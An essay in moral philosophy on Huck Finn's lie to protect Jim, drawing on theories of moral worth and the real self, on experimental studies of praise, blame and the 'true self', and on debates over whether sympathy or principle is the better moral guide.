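Many who praise Huck say that the lie reveals who he really is. In *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, Rudy-Hiller tests this idea by imagining that Huck overcomes his reluctance and tells the slave hunters about Jim. Rudy-Hiller calls this "inverse enkrasia," which means doing wrong by following a mistaken judgment that conflicts with one's own deepest values.

Rudy-Hiller's main target is Chandra Sripada's theory that a person's real self consists of what they care about, whether or not they know or approve of it. For Sripada, to care about something is to want it for its own sake, be committed to continuing to want it, tend to judge it favourably, and respond emotionally to how it fares. He holds that people are morally responsible only for acts that express something they care about. This fits the Huck of the novel, whose lie expresses his care for Jim.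 But if Huck turned Jim in only because he had learned that he ought to, the act would not express anything he cares about, and Sripada's theory would imply that he was not responsible for it. Rudy-Hiller thinks Huck would clearly be to blame.

Sripada could reply that this Huck must care at least a little about slavery or property. Rudy-Hiller answers with a distinction, adapted from Allan Gibbard, between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Someone who has kept kosher since childhood may realize that she has been following the rules without caring about them. Huck could follow the rule about runaways in the same way. He might then be less blameworthy than a wholehearted racist, but he would still have shown too little regard for Jim.

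Rudy-Hiller concludes that praise and blame depend on the regard for others people show in their actions, and that this regard need not reflect anything deep about them. So even if Huck deserves credit for acting on his sympathy, this does not show that his sympathy is his real self and his principles are not. The argument threatens Arpaly and Schroeder's whole self view less, since they count Huck's principles as part of him. If he had turned Jim in, they could blame him, but less than they would blame someone whose feelings supported the betrayal.

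The argument also assumes that Huck would be to blame if he turned Jim in, even though everyone he trusted had told him it was his duty. Some people would excuse him because he had been taught this. In a later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that anyone who excuses him must also deny him credit for the lie.

Arpaly compares two people who both act well. Diana wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Deirdre cares about the things that make acts right, such as people's wellbeing and autonomy. To show the difference, Arpaly imagines that a clever teacher convinces them both that morality requires something they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and says that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right.

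Many philosophers would like to say that both motives give right acts moral worth. Arpaly argues that this is inconsistent:

1. If a motive is good enough to give right acts moral worth, people are not to blame when it leads them to do wrong through an honest mistake.
2. Diana's motive leads her to do wrong whenever she honestly mistakes a wrong act for a right one. So if her motive gives right acts moral worth, honestly believing that one is doing right must excuse wrongdoing.
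3. If honestly believing that one is doing right removes blame, honestly believing that one is doing wrong must remove credit.
4. Huck honestly believes that he is doing wrong, so he deserves no credit. But if Deirdre's motive is enough for moral worth, he does deserve credit.

Arpaly supports the third step by comparing moral mistakes with factual ones. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins that she believes are poison.

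One could object that Huck's mistake is different from Eve's. If Eve thinks the vitamins are poison, she can't be giving them to Sasha because they are good for him. But Huck knows that his lie protects Jim, so he can lie for that reason. This is a good defence of Huck, but it also makes it harder to excuse him if he turned Jim in, because he would know that he was sending Jim back to slavery, which is what makes it wrong. Anyone who would praise Huck for lying but excuse him for turning Jim in therefore needs some other difference between praise and blame. One possibility is that blame can be unfair to someone who could not have known better, whereas praise does him no harm.

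Even so, how much blame Huck would deserve for turning Jim in depends on his motives. Arpaly thinks that devotion to a bad cause deserves no credit in itself, but that people can support one for a mixture of good and bad reasons. Her example is Hans Miklas, a character in Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, who joins the Nazis partly because he hates corruption and wants social justice. When he finds that corruption and injustice have got worse under Hitler, he publicly denounces the regime, knowing that this will destroy him. If Huck turned Jim in partly because he felt sorry for Miss Watson, his motives would be mixed too.

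### Which disputes depend on Huck's state of mind

Some of these disagreements would disappear if we knew exactly what Huck thought and felt. The table shows whether he would deserve credit under three possible requirements, depending on how we describe him.

| Description of Huck | He must act for what makes the lie right | He must also have some idea that he is doing right | He must know that he is doing right |
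|---|---|---|---|
| A reflex stops him, like the appeal of big eyes | No | No | No |
| Jim's situation moves him, and he is sure he is doing wrong | Yes | No | No |
| Jim's situation moves him, and he half-sees that he is right | Yes | Possibly | Only if this amounts to knowledge |
| Jim's situation moves him, and he knows that he is right | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Freedman and Johnson King think Huck partly sees that he is right. If so, Arpaly and Johnson King can both give him credit, and they disagree mainly about why he deserves it. Holton also thinks well of Huck, but doubts that readers would see him as a good boy if he acted on the mere fellow-feeling Bennett describes. This objection depends on what Huck's feeling responds to. If he is simply fond of Jim and would have protected a kind slaveholder just as readily, Arpaly has much less reason to praise him.

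The theories differ most clearly on a Huck who responds to Jim's situation but is sure he is doing wrong. Learning more about Twain's Huck could show that he does not fit this description, but it would not settle whether someone who did would deserve credit.

Arpaly also gives a less dramatic example from outside the novel. Ted thinks that drinking, gambling and casual sex are immoral, and says that he doesn't care much about morality. But he does care that people are not miserable and that his friends are happy. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he correctly judges that talking over a drink would help her, so he buys her one, although he believes that this is wrong.

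Ted need not be akratic, since he may never have judged that he should put morality first. Whether he deserves credit is therefore separate from whether he acts against his best judgment. He is also less puzzling than a Huck who consistently treats Jim as an equal while believing this is a moral mistake. Holton doubts that such a Huck could exist, and thinks he would be baffled by his own behaviour. Ted can easily explain his behaviour by saying that he wanted to help Clarissa, even though he doesn't think of helping her as a moral reason.

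Arpaly rejects the suggestion that Ted means something different by "immoral." Her reason is that Kant thought it was wrong to sell one's hair, and nobody concludes that he was not talking about morality. If she is right, people like Ted may be fairly common, and anyone who thinks credit requires moral knowledge has to deny that Ted deserves credit for helping his friend.

### An unequal friendship

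In *Moral agency under oppression*, Hirji (2024) questions whether Huck deserves credit, for a reason that does not depend on what he believed. She argues that oppression limits how praiseworthy people's actions can be, even when they do the right thing for the right reasons. Her main example is Jim, who gives up his chance of escape near the end of the novel to stay with the wounded Tom.

Readers usually see this as proof of Jim's nobility. Hirji thinks it can also look like a failure of self-respect, because he risks his freedom for a boy who has been using him for amusement, in a society that expects him to put white lives before his own. She uses Marilyn Frye's term "double bind" for a situation in which every choice open to an oppressed person brings some penalty. If Jim stays, he shows that slavery has not stopped him from caring about people, but he also does what a slave society expects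 of him. If he runs, he asserts the value of his own life but leaves someone who needs help. Hirji concludes that he cannot fully express his good qualities either way.

Slavery also affects Jim's friendship with Huck. Jim is a grown man, while Huck is a thirteen-year-old who believes slaves are property and who could end Jim's life at any moment. Hirji thinks that Jim has good reason to value the friendship, because no other relationship is safe for him, but that he deserves a better friend. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Boxill, she adds that Jim would find it hard to know whether he loves Huck for who Huck is or because he needs to love him to survive.

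Hirji argues that Jim's oppression limits Huck's praiseworthiness. The scene in the canoe suggests one reason. When Jim calls out that Huck is his best friend, he is speaking to someone who can have him captured. Huck responds well to Jim's trust, but he can decide whether Jim stays free only because of slavery. Arpaly could reply that praise depends on how much Huck cares about Jim, and that he can care deeply about someone over whom he has unjust power. But when Huck lies to the slave hunters, he also declines to use a power he should never have had, and it is not obvious how much praise anyone deserves for that.

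## How people judge such cases in experiments

Arpaly and Schroeder appeal to readers' sense that Huck is a good boy. Researchers have since described people like him to hundreds of volunteers. On average, the volunteers gave a fair amount of praise to someone who does the right thing against his own bad principles. But they also tended to think that a person's true self is whichever side of him they approve of, so their admiration is weaker evidence about what Huck is like.

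### A racist who helps

In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) compare Huck with JoJo, a character invented by the philosopher Susan Wolf. JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up admiring his father. As an adult he has people tortured on a whim and sees nothing wrong with it. Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for his actions, because his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. If she is right, one might expect a bad upbringing to reduce Huck's credit too.

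Participants in a study by Faraci and Shoemaker rated JoJo's blameworthiness at about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly lower than that of someone who did the same thing without JoJo's childhood. To find out whether praise works the same way, Faraci and Shoemaker wrote four stories about Tom, a white man who believes he is morally obligated to humiliate people who are not white. At 25 he moves to another town and sees a Black man fall in the street. In two of the stories, Tom spits on the man, as his beliefs require. In the other two, he would usually spit, but this time he goes against his beliefs and helps the man up.

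The stories also differ in Tom's upbringing. In one version he grows up in New Orleans, learns to respect everyone equally, and chooses racism as an adult. In the other he grows up on an isolated island in Louisiana, where he learns racism as a child. Between 83 and 85 people read each story and rated from 1 to 7 how blameworthy or praiseworthy Tom was. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, later repeated the experiment with 307 people online.

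| What Tom learned as a child | What he does | Rating | First experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for everyone | Spits on the man | Blame | 6.68 | 6.6 |
| Racism | Spits on the man | Blame | 5.40 | 5.5 |
| Respect for everyone | Helps him up | Praise | 4.28 | 4.3 |
| Racism | Helps him up | Praise | 5.40 | 4.9 |

In the first experiment, a racist upbringing reduced blame by about one standard deviation and increased praise by about two-thirds of one. In the repeat, blame fell by nearly as much, but praise rose by only about half as much. The claim that a bad upbringing does not reduce praise is therefore safer than the claim that it increases praise.

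These answers do not fit Arpaly's claim that if an honest moral mistake removes blame, it must also remove credit. When the Tom who had learned racism as a child spat on the man, participants partly excused him, but when he helped the man, they did not give him less credit. The participants could be inconsistent, though, and Arpaly's argument is about what they ought to say.

The praise ratings are also hard to interpret because the other Tom learned to respect everyone and chose racism anyway. People may be rating him lower for that choice rather than giving the island Tom extra credit for his ignorance. Neither experiment includes a Tom who helps because he believes in equality, so the experiments cannot show whether people would give Huck more credit if he knew he was doing right.

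Faraci and Shoemaker explain the ratings by proposing that people take into account how hard it is for Tom to see what he should do. They compare him to someone who has heard since childhood that the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can look like either animal, is a picture of a duck. If he quickly sees the rabbit too, people will be impressed. But this explanation suggests that the Tom who helps has seen something of why he should, which is close to what Freedman and Johnson King think about Huck. The stories do not say why Tom helps, and nobody asked the participants whether he had any idea that he was doing right. The ratings therefore do not settle whether people would praise someone who had no such idea.

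### Impulses a person would rather not have

Bennett's Huck is overcome by sympathy and sees this as a weakness in himself. In *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003) studied how people judge acts that result from overwhelming feelings. In one of their stories, Jack gives a homeless man his only jacket on a freezing day, either deliberately or out of uncontrollable sympathy. In another, he smashes the window of a car parked too close to his own, either calmly or in uncontrollable anger.

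In the first experiment, 189 Yale undergraduates gave less blame for bad acts when they were impulsive, but roughly the same praise for good acts either way. Pizarro and colleagues suggest that people assume others would want to have their good impulses but not their bad ones. In another experiment, 37 students rated from 1 to 9 how much the characters wanted their impulses, and the average was 6.8 for good acts and 4.8 for impulsive bad ones.

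A further experiment, with 47 students, is closer to Huck's case. In some of its stories, the character acted on a good impulse but would rather not have had it. The students gave these characters less praise. If Huck wishes he were not so soft about Jim, this result suggests people would think less of him for it.

This is consistent with the results about Tom, because the comparisons are different. People might praise Huck less than a boy who was glad to help Jim, but more than a boy who had learned better, adopted the slaveholders' code anyway, and then told the same lie. Which scene they have in mind also matters. On the raft after the lie, Huck blames himself for being weak, but when he later tries to pray, he admits that he doesn't really want to change.

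The difference between praise and blame is less certain than the first experiments suggest. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) gave the same kind of stories to 327 people online. Acting on impulse reduced blame from 7.93 to 7.24 on a 9-point scale, and praise from 6.96 to 6.66. Only the fall in blame was statistically significant, but the two falls did not differ significantly from each other (p = .08), so people may also give slightly less praise for impulsive acts.

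### Which side people call the true self

Many people talk about a "true self", the person someone really is deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked what people include in it when someone's beliefs and feelings conflict. One of their characters, Mark, appears in two versions. In one, he is an evangelical Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and teaches people to resist same-sex attraction, but is attracted to men himself. In the other, he is a secular humanist who believes homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and teaches people to resist negative feelings about it, but has such feelings himself. The table gives the approximate percentages, as Faraci and Shoemaker report them.

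| Participants | Mark's belief and feeling | Only his feelings express his true self | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Thinks homosexuality wrong, attracted to men | 57% | 30% |
| Liberals | Thinks it acceptable, has negative feelings | 38% | 43% |
| Conservatives | Thinks it wrong, attracted to men | 26% | 42% |
| Conservatives | Thinks it acceptable, has negative feelings | 68% | 20% |

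Liberals were more likely to count only Mark's feelings as part of his true self when he was attracted to men, and conservatives were more likely to do so when he disliked the idea of same-sex couples. So both groups were more likely to exclude his belief from his true self when they disagreed with it.

Newman and colleagues found something similar with a story that Knobe and Roedder had loosely based on Huck for a 2009 study. The character who corresponds to Huck is called Jim. He lives in a very racist culture and shares its views, but he sometimes feels drawn towards racial equality and acts on the feeling, though he wishes he could stop. In the reversed version, he lives in a culture that believes in equality and shares that belief, but he feels drawn towards discrimination. Fifty-four undergraduates rated statements about him from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). On average,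 they gave 4.07 to the statement that his true self drew him towards equality and 5.63 to the corresponding statement about discrimination.

Both versions of this character share the beliefs of the people around them, yet the students judged them differently. So it does not seem that people discount Huck's principles simply because he picked them up from his neighbours. The students' views were mild, however. An average of 4.07 is less than one point from the middle of the scale, so they did not firmly hold that the racist was an egalitarian deep down.

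The general tendency to see the true self as good has held up well. In two simpler studies, Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked 130 and 201 people about characters who change, such as a deadbeat father who improves. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. People again saw improvements as more reflective of the true self than changes for the worse. Measured by partial eta squared, which shows how much of the variation in answers an effect explains, the effect was about half as large as in the original (0.20, compared with 0.39). The effect of participants' own politics was much larger than before (0.35, compared with 0.04).

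Lee and Feldman did not repeat the study about Mark, partly because it involves religion, which they considered sensitive. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only their replication of the 2014 paper. The study about Mark, which most resembles Huck's conflict between belief and feeling, therefore still needs a direct replication.

Lee and Feldman also cite work by De Freitas and colleagues that found the tendency across cultures, but it may have limits. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Umbres objects that people often denigrate outgroups such as Roma and Jews. Strohminger replies that, in unpublished data, people had less negative attitudes to outgroup members when researchers encouraged them to think about those members' true selves. This suggests that people can extend the assumption to outsiders when prompted,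 but it doesn't show that they usually do.

### Giving up a bad resolution

Huck says he was too weak to tell the slave hunters the truth. May and Holton found in 2012 that people are more willing to call an action weak-willed if they think it is morally wrong. Newman and colleagues confirmed this with stories by Sousa and Mauro. In one, John is a professional assassin who decides to give up killing, but the money tempts him and he kills again. In the other, he decides to go on killing, but the feeling that it is wrong sways him and he looks for a non-violent job. In both stories he still thinks his original decision was best, so he is akratic in both, and inversely akratic in the second.

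In the experiment, 139 people online read one of these stories or a similar one about a robber. They rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 9, that John showed weakness of will. The average rating was 5.73 when he went back to crime and 2.74 when he gave it up. So most people would probably disagree with Huck that his lie was a failure of will.

Newman and colleagues explain this by saying that people call someone weak-willed when he acts against his true self, and that people assume the true self is good. But when participants rated whether John had acted against his true self, the averages were 3.42 when he returned to crime and 2.67 when he gave it up. Both are below the middle of the scale, and the 0.75-point difference seems too small to account for most of the 3-point difference in the other ratings.

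Holton's own definition of weakness of will suggests a simpler explanation. Under that definition, people are not weak-willed if they had good reason to give up their resolution. The wrongness of murder is a good reason for an assassin to give up his resolution to kill, even if he doesn't recognize it as one. Participants may have had this in mind without any theory about who he is deep down.

In a final experiment, Newman and colleagues told 570 people that a character was either fundamentally good or fundamentally evil before they read about him. Overall, people judged the evil character differently than the good one, which is some evidence that beliefs about the true self cause the other judgments. But the effects were small for weakness of will (0.16 standard deviations) and for what the character values (0.10), the two judgments closest to Huck's case.

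### What the reaction to Huck can support

The true-self studies weaken the case some of Huck's admirers make, based on their reaction to the lie, that his sympathy is a deeper part of him than his principles. If Huck's neighbours had heard about the lie, they would probably have said that the real Huck was the boy who wanted to turn Jim in, and that his sympathy was a lapse. They and modern readers would each be picking out the side of him they approve of, so neither reaction would be much evidence of how his mind works.

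But approval does not fully explain these judgments. In each group, between 68% and 88% of people counted Mark's feelings as part of his true self, whether or not they approved of them (the sum of the last two columns of the table about Mark). In three of the four groups, this was more than the largest share that could have included his beliefs. So people may also give weight to feelings simply because they are feelings. But sexual attraction and aversion are unusual feelings, because many people think of them as fixed early in life, whereas Huck's affection for Jim is recent.

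Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that people generally assume others are good deep down. They suggest that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when something outside him, such as a racist upbringing, helps explain his bad behaviour. They point out that the Tom who chose racism for himself got a great deal of blame for spitting and only moderate praise for helping, which would be unexpected if people assumed he was good. This comparison is weak evidence, because spitting on a man may be worse than helping him up is good. Guglielmo and Malle also report in *Asymmetric morality* that blame is generally more extreme than praise. And if praise is mainly for building relationships, as Anderson, Crockett and Pizarro (2020) propose, the low praise rating might partly reflect a reluctance to befriend a racist.

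Faraci and Shoemaker add that an observer loses nothing by giving someone the benefit of the doubt, and that people might be less lenient if they imagined Tom spitting on them. Similarly, readers may find it easy to forgive Huck for setting out to betray Jim because they, unlike Jim hiding in the water, were in no danger.

The best reply to the true-self studies is that Arpaly's theory doesn't require feelings to be deeper than beliefs. She gives Huck credit because what moved him is what makes the lie right, and she would give no such credit to someone whose feelings drew them towards discrimination. So she should expect people to treat good and bad feelings differently, and on her view this is not a bias.

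This reply protects her theory, but it limits what we can conclude from people's reaction to Huck. They can recognize that his feeling was good only if they already know that slavery is wrong. Modern readers have plenty of other grounds for believing that, but on a moral question they are mistaken about, they might admire the wrong feelings just as much.

The experiments also don't show whether people care about Huck's motive, as Arpaly does, or mainly about his doing the right thing. A better test would keep Tom's upbringing, beliefs and action the same and change only his reason for helping. In one version he would help because the man looks hurt, and in the other because he wants to impress a woman across the street. If people praised the first Tom much more, that would support Arpaly's view that motives matter. The researchers would also have to ask whether people thought he had any idea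 that he was doing right, because otherwise Johnson King could say they were praising him for that.

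## When sympathy is the worse guide

Modern readers can trust Huck's sympathy because they already know he was wrong about slavery. People don't have that kind of knowledge when their feelings and principles conflict over a question they haven't settled. Bennett wants them to check their principles against their sympathies, but he doesn't think they should always follow their sympathies, and he refuses to give his own "a blank cheque in advance."

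### Bennett's exceptions

The mother who wants to keep her screaming child from the doctor feels sympathy for the right person. Her mistake would be to respond only to the fear she can see, and not to the illness the doctor might find. If she could feel the child's pain next week as vividly as its terror now, sympathy would probably lead her to let the doctor treat the child. The principle that sick children should see a doctor makes up for this limit in her sympathy.

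Bennett's other example is the Second World War. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side, although many ghastly incidents might have led a soldier to doubt it. He says such a soldier should have kept his sympathies subordinate and not let them make him a pacifist. The soldier sees the people his own side kills, but not most of the people who will suffer if it loses. Unlike the mother, he has to weigh some people against others, and his feelings favour those in front of him.

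Bennett doesn't explain how the soldier could tell that his pity was misleading him while Huck's was not. Telling the soldier that his principles are good and Huck's are bad wouldn't help, because Huck thinks his own are good too. As Bennett points out, nobody can coherently call the principles he accepts bad, any more than he can believe something and call it false. He can only suspect that some of them are mistaken, without knowing which.

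Bennett also thinks people need principles because sympathy comes and goes, and principles can guide someone when he is mean, angry or depressed. Huck gives up this protection when he decides to do whatever comes handiest, and Clarke traces Huck's part in tormenting Jim to that decision. If Huck had gone on thinking about right and wrong, he might still have joined in, but he would have had a chance to see what he was doing.

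### Whom Huck feels sorry for

Bennett counts Huck's thoughts about Miss Watson as reasons, but they also express sympathy in Bennett's broad sense of the word. Huck is so miserable about treating her meanly that he almost wishes he were dead. He says nothing this strong about Jim in the canoe scene. So Huck's principles oppose his sympathy for Jim but support his sympathy for Miss Watson.

Clarke also finds sympathy for a slaveholder when Huck sides with the owner of Jim's children, and says that here Huck's sympathies reinforce his bad morality. This example is weaker than the Miss Watson one, because Huck's complaint that the owner had never harmed him sounds more like a thought about fairness than sympathy for the owner.

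Huck's lack of feeling for Jim's children is harder to explain away. Clarke thinks that if Jim's family had been white, Huck would probably have extended some of his sympathy for Jim to them. Instead, he regards them as property, and his disappointment that Jim would steal them overwhelms any sympathy he might have felt. Clarke concludes that sympathies shaped by someone's principles can't reliably check those principles.

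This is right about the children, but Huck's code didn't stop him from caring about Jim, whom he has lived with. Twain's own childhood is evidence that sympathy doesn't become a good check on principles just because people know each other well, though Huck's case might suggest that it does.

### Comrades in Hannibal

Twain grew up in Hannibal, Missouri, the model for Huck's home town. In a 1906 recollection that Holton quotes, he says he and the other white children were friends with all the Black people they knew. Those their own age were "comrades, and yet not comrades," because colour and condition put a "subtle line" between them that both sides were aware of. He based Jim partly on an enslaved man called Uncle Dan'l, whom he remembered as an affectionate friend and adviser.

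None of this made the young Twain object to slavery. One reason may be that, as he mentions in passing, if the slaves had an aversion to slavery, "they were wise and said nothing." A white child who played with enslaved children every day would have seen when they were hurt or frightened, but might never have heard what they thought about being owned. Sympathy can respond only to what people reveal, and enslaved people had good reason to hide their views on slavery. Jim has to trust Huck before he tells him how much he wants to be free.

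Someone who comes to care about one member of a despised group sometimes comes to feel differently about the others too, but he may not. In *Empathy and Attitudes*, Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues (1997) induced people to feel empathy for a young woman with AIDS in one experiment and for a homeless man in another. The participants' attitudes towards people with AIDS, or towards the homeless, then became more positive.

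Huck instead treats Jim as an exception who is "white inside." Clarke compares this with apartheid South Africa, which classed some foreigners of other races as "honorary whites" and gave them a higher status than its own non-white citizens. Huck may have had more reason to make an exception than the participants did. To think better of Black people in general, he would have had to question the way everyone he knew lived, while the participants could think better of homeless people without giving up much.

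### Moving one child up the list

In Huck's case, the person he can hear is also the one who most needs his help. Batson (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, studied what people do when these are different people. In one experiment, participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictitious ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make her life more comfortable. Some participants were told to stay objective while listening, and others to imagine how Sheri felt.

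Then they could all move Sheri into a group of children who would get help immediately. They knew this would mean a longer wait for children who were ahead of her because they had greater needs, had applied earlier or had less time to live. About 33% of those who had tried to stay objective moved her up, compared with 73% of those who had imagined her feelings.

Those who moved Sheri were not wrong to care about her, since she was very ill. But they hadn't heard from the other children, some of whom were worse off. They may have felt much as Huck did in the canoe, because they knew a rule against helping and had listened to one person whom the rule would hurt. Most of those who imagined Sheri's feelings acted on their sympathy. Some of them may have judged that they ought to leave her in place. They would then have been akratic, but not inversely akratic, because the rule was fair. The feeling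 of being torn between a principle and a person therefore doesn't show which is right.

### One girl or three million people

Other researchers have argued that sympathy leads people to give too little weight to how many others they could help. In 1987 the public gave over $700,000 for "Baby Jessica," who had fallen into a well in Texas, though the same money could have saved many other children. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested whether people give more to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones, and whether thinking about the difference makes them more consistent.

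The researchers paid people on a university campus five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children and an envelope in which they could return some of the money. Some letters had a picture and description of one little girl. Others gave statistics, such as that three million Zambians faced hunger. In the first study, with 121 participants, half the letters also explained that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In a later study, 165 participants first answered either questions about their feelings or arithmetic problems. The table shows the average donations.

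| What participants did before deciding | Letter about one girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read about the difference in giving | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Answered questions about feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
| Did arithmetic | $1.19 | $1.54 |

Learning about the inconsistency made people more consistent, but only because they gave less to the girl. Combining the two appeals had a similar effect. In a study with 159 participants, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about the girl alone and $1.43 when the letter also included the statistics. Small and colleagues conclude that deliberation weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for the many. If so, someone who learned to distrust his sympathy might just become less kind.

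The first study gives a reason to doubt that sympathy explains these results. Small and colleagues also asked participants how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt. Those who read about the girl did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics, though they gave more than twice as much when they had no lesson. Their donations correlated more strongly with their feelings (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but this is only suggestive.

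A bigger problem is that the effect may not exist. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the work in *Sympathy and callousness*, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and it failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations (partial eta squared 0.000, 95% confidence interval up to 0.003), compared with an original estimate of 0.06. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed 41 effects from earlier experiments. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was only 0.05, and it fell to 0.002 once they allowed for journals tending to publish positive results.

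A related claim is that people help less as the number of victims grows, whether or not they know who the victims are. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, supports this. Combining studies makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises if researchers don't publish their failures. People may well be insensitive to numbers, but how much they give to one little girl is a poor basis for a case against sympathy.

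### The case against empathy

Critics of empathy have drawn on both kinds of evidence. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us and leaves everyone else in the dark. It is also insensitive to how many people are affected. He recommends compassion guided by reasoning instead. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that people can make moral judgments and act on them without empathy, and that anger and guilt motivate them more. Clarke thinks Bennett's defenders can't ignore this work, because Twain also describes sympathies that follow a society's prejudices.

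Bloom objects to sharing other people's feelings but not to caring about other people. Huck feels sick when Jim calls out joyfully from the raft, so he isn't sharing Jim's joy, and what stops him from turning Jim in may be closer to Bloom's compassion. But the criticism that feelings favour whoever is closest applies to compassion too. Huck can care about Jim without sharing his emotions and still not care about Jim's children.

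A better reply to Bloom and Prinz is that principles can have the same faults as empathy, so showing that empathy is biased doesn't show that people would do better by relying on their principles. Huck's neighbours and Himmler's generals both held principles about whose losses counted. *The psychology of altruism*, an article published by the British Psychological Society, notes that many supposedly moral beliefs make people care about some groups while being indifferent or aggressive towards others, and gives terrorism as one result.

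When sympathy and principle disagree, how good a guide sympathy is depends on how good the principles are. To take invented numbers, suppose that someone's sympathy is right in 70 out of 100 choices between two options, his principles are right in 90, and the mistakes are independent. Sympathy will be right and principle wrong in 7 of the choices (70% of 10), while principle will be right and sympathy wrong in 27 (30% of 90). So sympathy is right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, or about 21%. If his sympathy is just as reliable but his principles are right in only 40 choices, sympathy is right in 42 of the 54 disagreements, or about 78%.

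The calculation also shows why it is a mistake to judge sympathy only by its failures. The rule for Sheri's waiting list was fair, so going against it was bound to look bad. If participants were given an unjust rule instead, those who imagined the victim's feelings might do better.

But it is unrealistic to assume that the mistakes are independent. If Clarke is right that Huck's code shapes his sympathies, the code and the sympathies will often be wrong together, as they are about Jim's children. Huck feels no conflict in that case, so he has no warning that something is wrong.

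### People who hid Jews

Samuel and Pearl Oliner collected some of the best evidence about what moves people to do right when the people around them are doing wrong. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), they interviewed 406 people who had rescued Jews in Nazi-occupied Europe. They divided them according to what had first prompted them to help:

- 52% acted on the norms of a group they belonged to, such as a church, a family or a resistance network.
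- 37% acted from empathy, often because they were face to face with someone in distress.
- 11% acted on principles of their own, such as justice or a duty to care for everyone.

On these figures, empathy prompted more than three times as many rescuers as independent principle. This counts against the idea that people would do better in a moral emergency if they set their feelings aside. It doesn't show that empathy is more reliable than principle, because the figures cover only people who helped. Many others must have felt pity for a neighbour and done nothing. And if very few people in occupied Europe had firm principles of their own, the 11% of rescuers who acted on principle could be a large share of the people who had them.

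The largest group of rescuers complicates the comparison between sympathy and principle. They did what people they respected expected of them, which is also how Huck learned that he should return runaway slaves. Whether this led someone to hide a family or report it depended on whom he respected. The rescuers were also interviewed about forty years later, when most people had come to admire what they had done. Rescuers may have forgotten any doubts they had, so it is hard to know how many, like Huck, thought they were doing wrong.

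### When a feeling is worth heeding

Sympathy is most likely to mislead us when an act affects people we feel nothing for because they are out of sight. We can test a feeling by imagining everyone else affected as vividly as the person in front of us, and seeing whether we still want to do the same thing. Participants who did this for the children ahead of Sheri would probably leave her where she was. Bennett's soldier would have to imagine the people in occupied countries, and the mother would have to imagine her child a week later.

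Huck's feeling for Jim passes this test, even if he gives full weight to Miss Watson's interests. She would lose the eight hundred dollars she could have got for Jim, but if Jim is caught, he will lose his freedom and probably any chance of seeing his family again. Considering Jim's wife and children strengthens the case for protecting him.

Sympathy is also weaker evidence when a person's upbringing would have produced it anyway. Huck's town would have taught him to pity Miss Watson, so his pity for her is little evidence that the town is right. His feeling for Jim goes against what he has learned, so it must have some other source. Because that source could be mere fondness, the feeling gives him a reason to look again at the principle but not yet to drop it.

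Finally, a person who sympathizes needs to know what is at stake for the other person, who must be free to say so. Jim can tell Huck what he wants, which the children Twain played with could not safely do. But Huck's code affects whom else he chooses to consider. If he were asked in the canoe to consider everyone his choice would affect, he would start with Miss Watson. He might also mention the man who owned Jim's children, and he could easily leave out the children.

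## How a feeling becomes a changed principle

When Jim talks of getting his children back, Huck has a chance to extend his feeling for one man to other people. If he had taken it, he would have noticed that he felt sick at the thought of betraying Jim, and asked whether this meant the duty to betray him was wrong in some way. If he decided that it did, he could have asked whether the same was true of Jim's wife and children, and then of people he had never met. Eventually he would have had to defend his new view to someone like Tom Sawyer. Even then, slavery would have continued until many others agreed with him.

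In the novel, Huck notices the feeling, but it doesn't occur to him that it might be evidence about what his duty is. After lying to protect Jim, he works out that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and concludes that there is no use doing right when it is more trouble than doing wrong and "the wages is just the same." He sees his misery only as something that makes his duty hard to do. So he stops trying to be good but still believes that runaways should be turned in.

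### Bennett's proposal and Wilfred Owen

Bennett thinks Huck missed a third option besides obeying his principles and giving them up. People can live by principles and still control what those principles are, for example by checking them against their sympathies. Sometimes this takes hardly any thought. Someone can become unable to go on holding a principle because it clashes too badly with the pity or revulsion he feels when he sees what it leads to.

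Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen. The First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into what Bennett calls a virtual pacifist. Owen gave up the principle, expressed by the Latin poet Horace, that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. In a poem titled after Horace's line, Owen watches a man who was too slow to put on his gas mask. The man seems to drown in front of him, and keeps drowning in Owen's dreams. Owen then says that anyone who had walked behind the wagon carrying the man and heard the blood in his lungs would stop repeating Horace's line, "the old Lie", to children.

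Unlike Huck, Owen moves from one man's death to a general claim, and he thinks his horror gives other people a reason to accept that claim too. He also tries to make his readers feel the horror.

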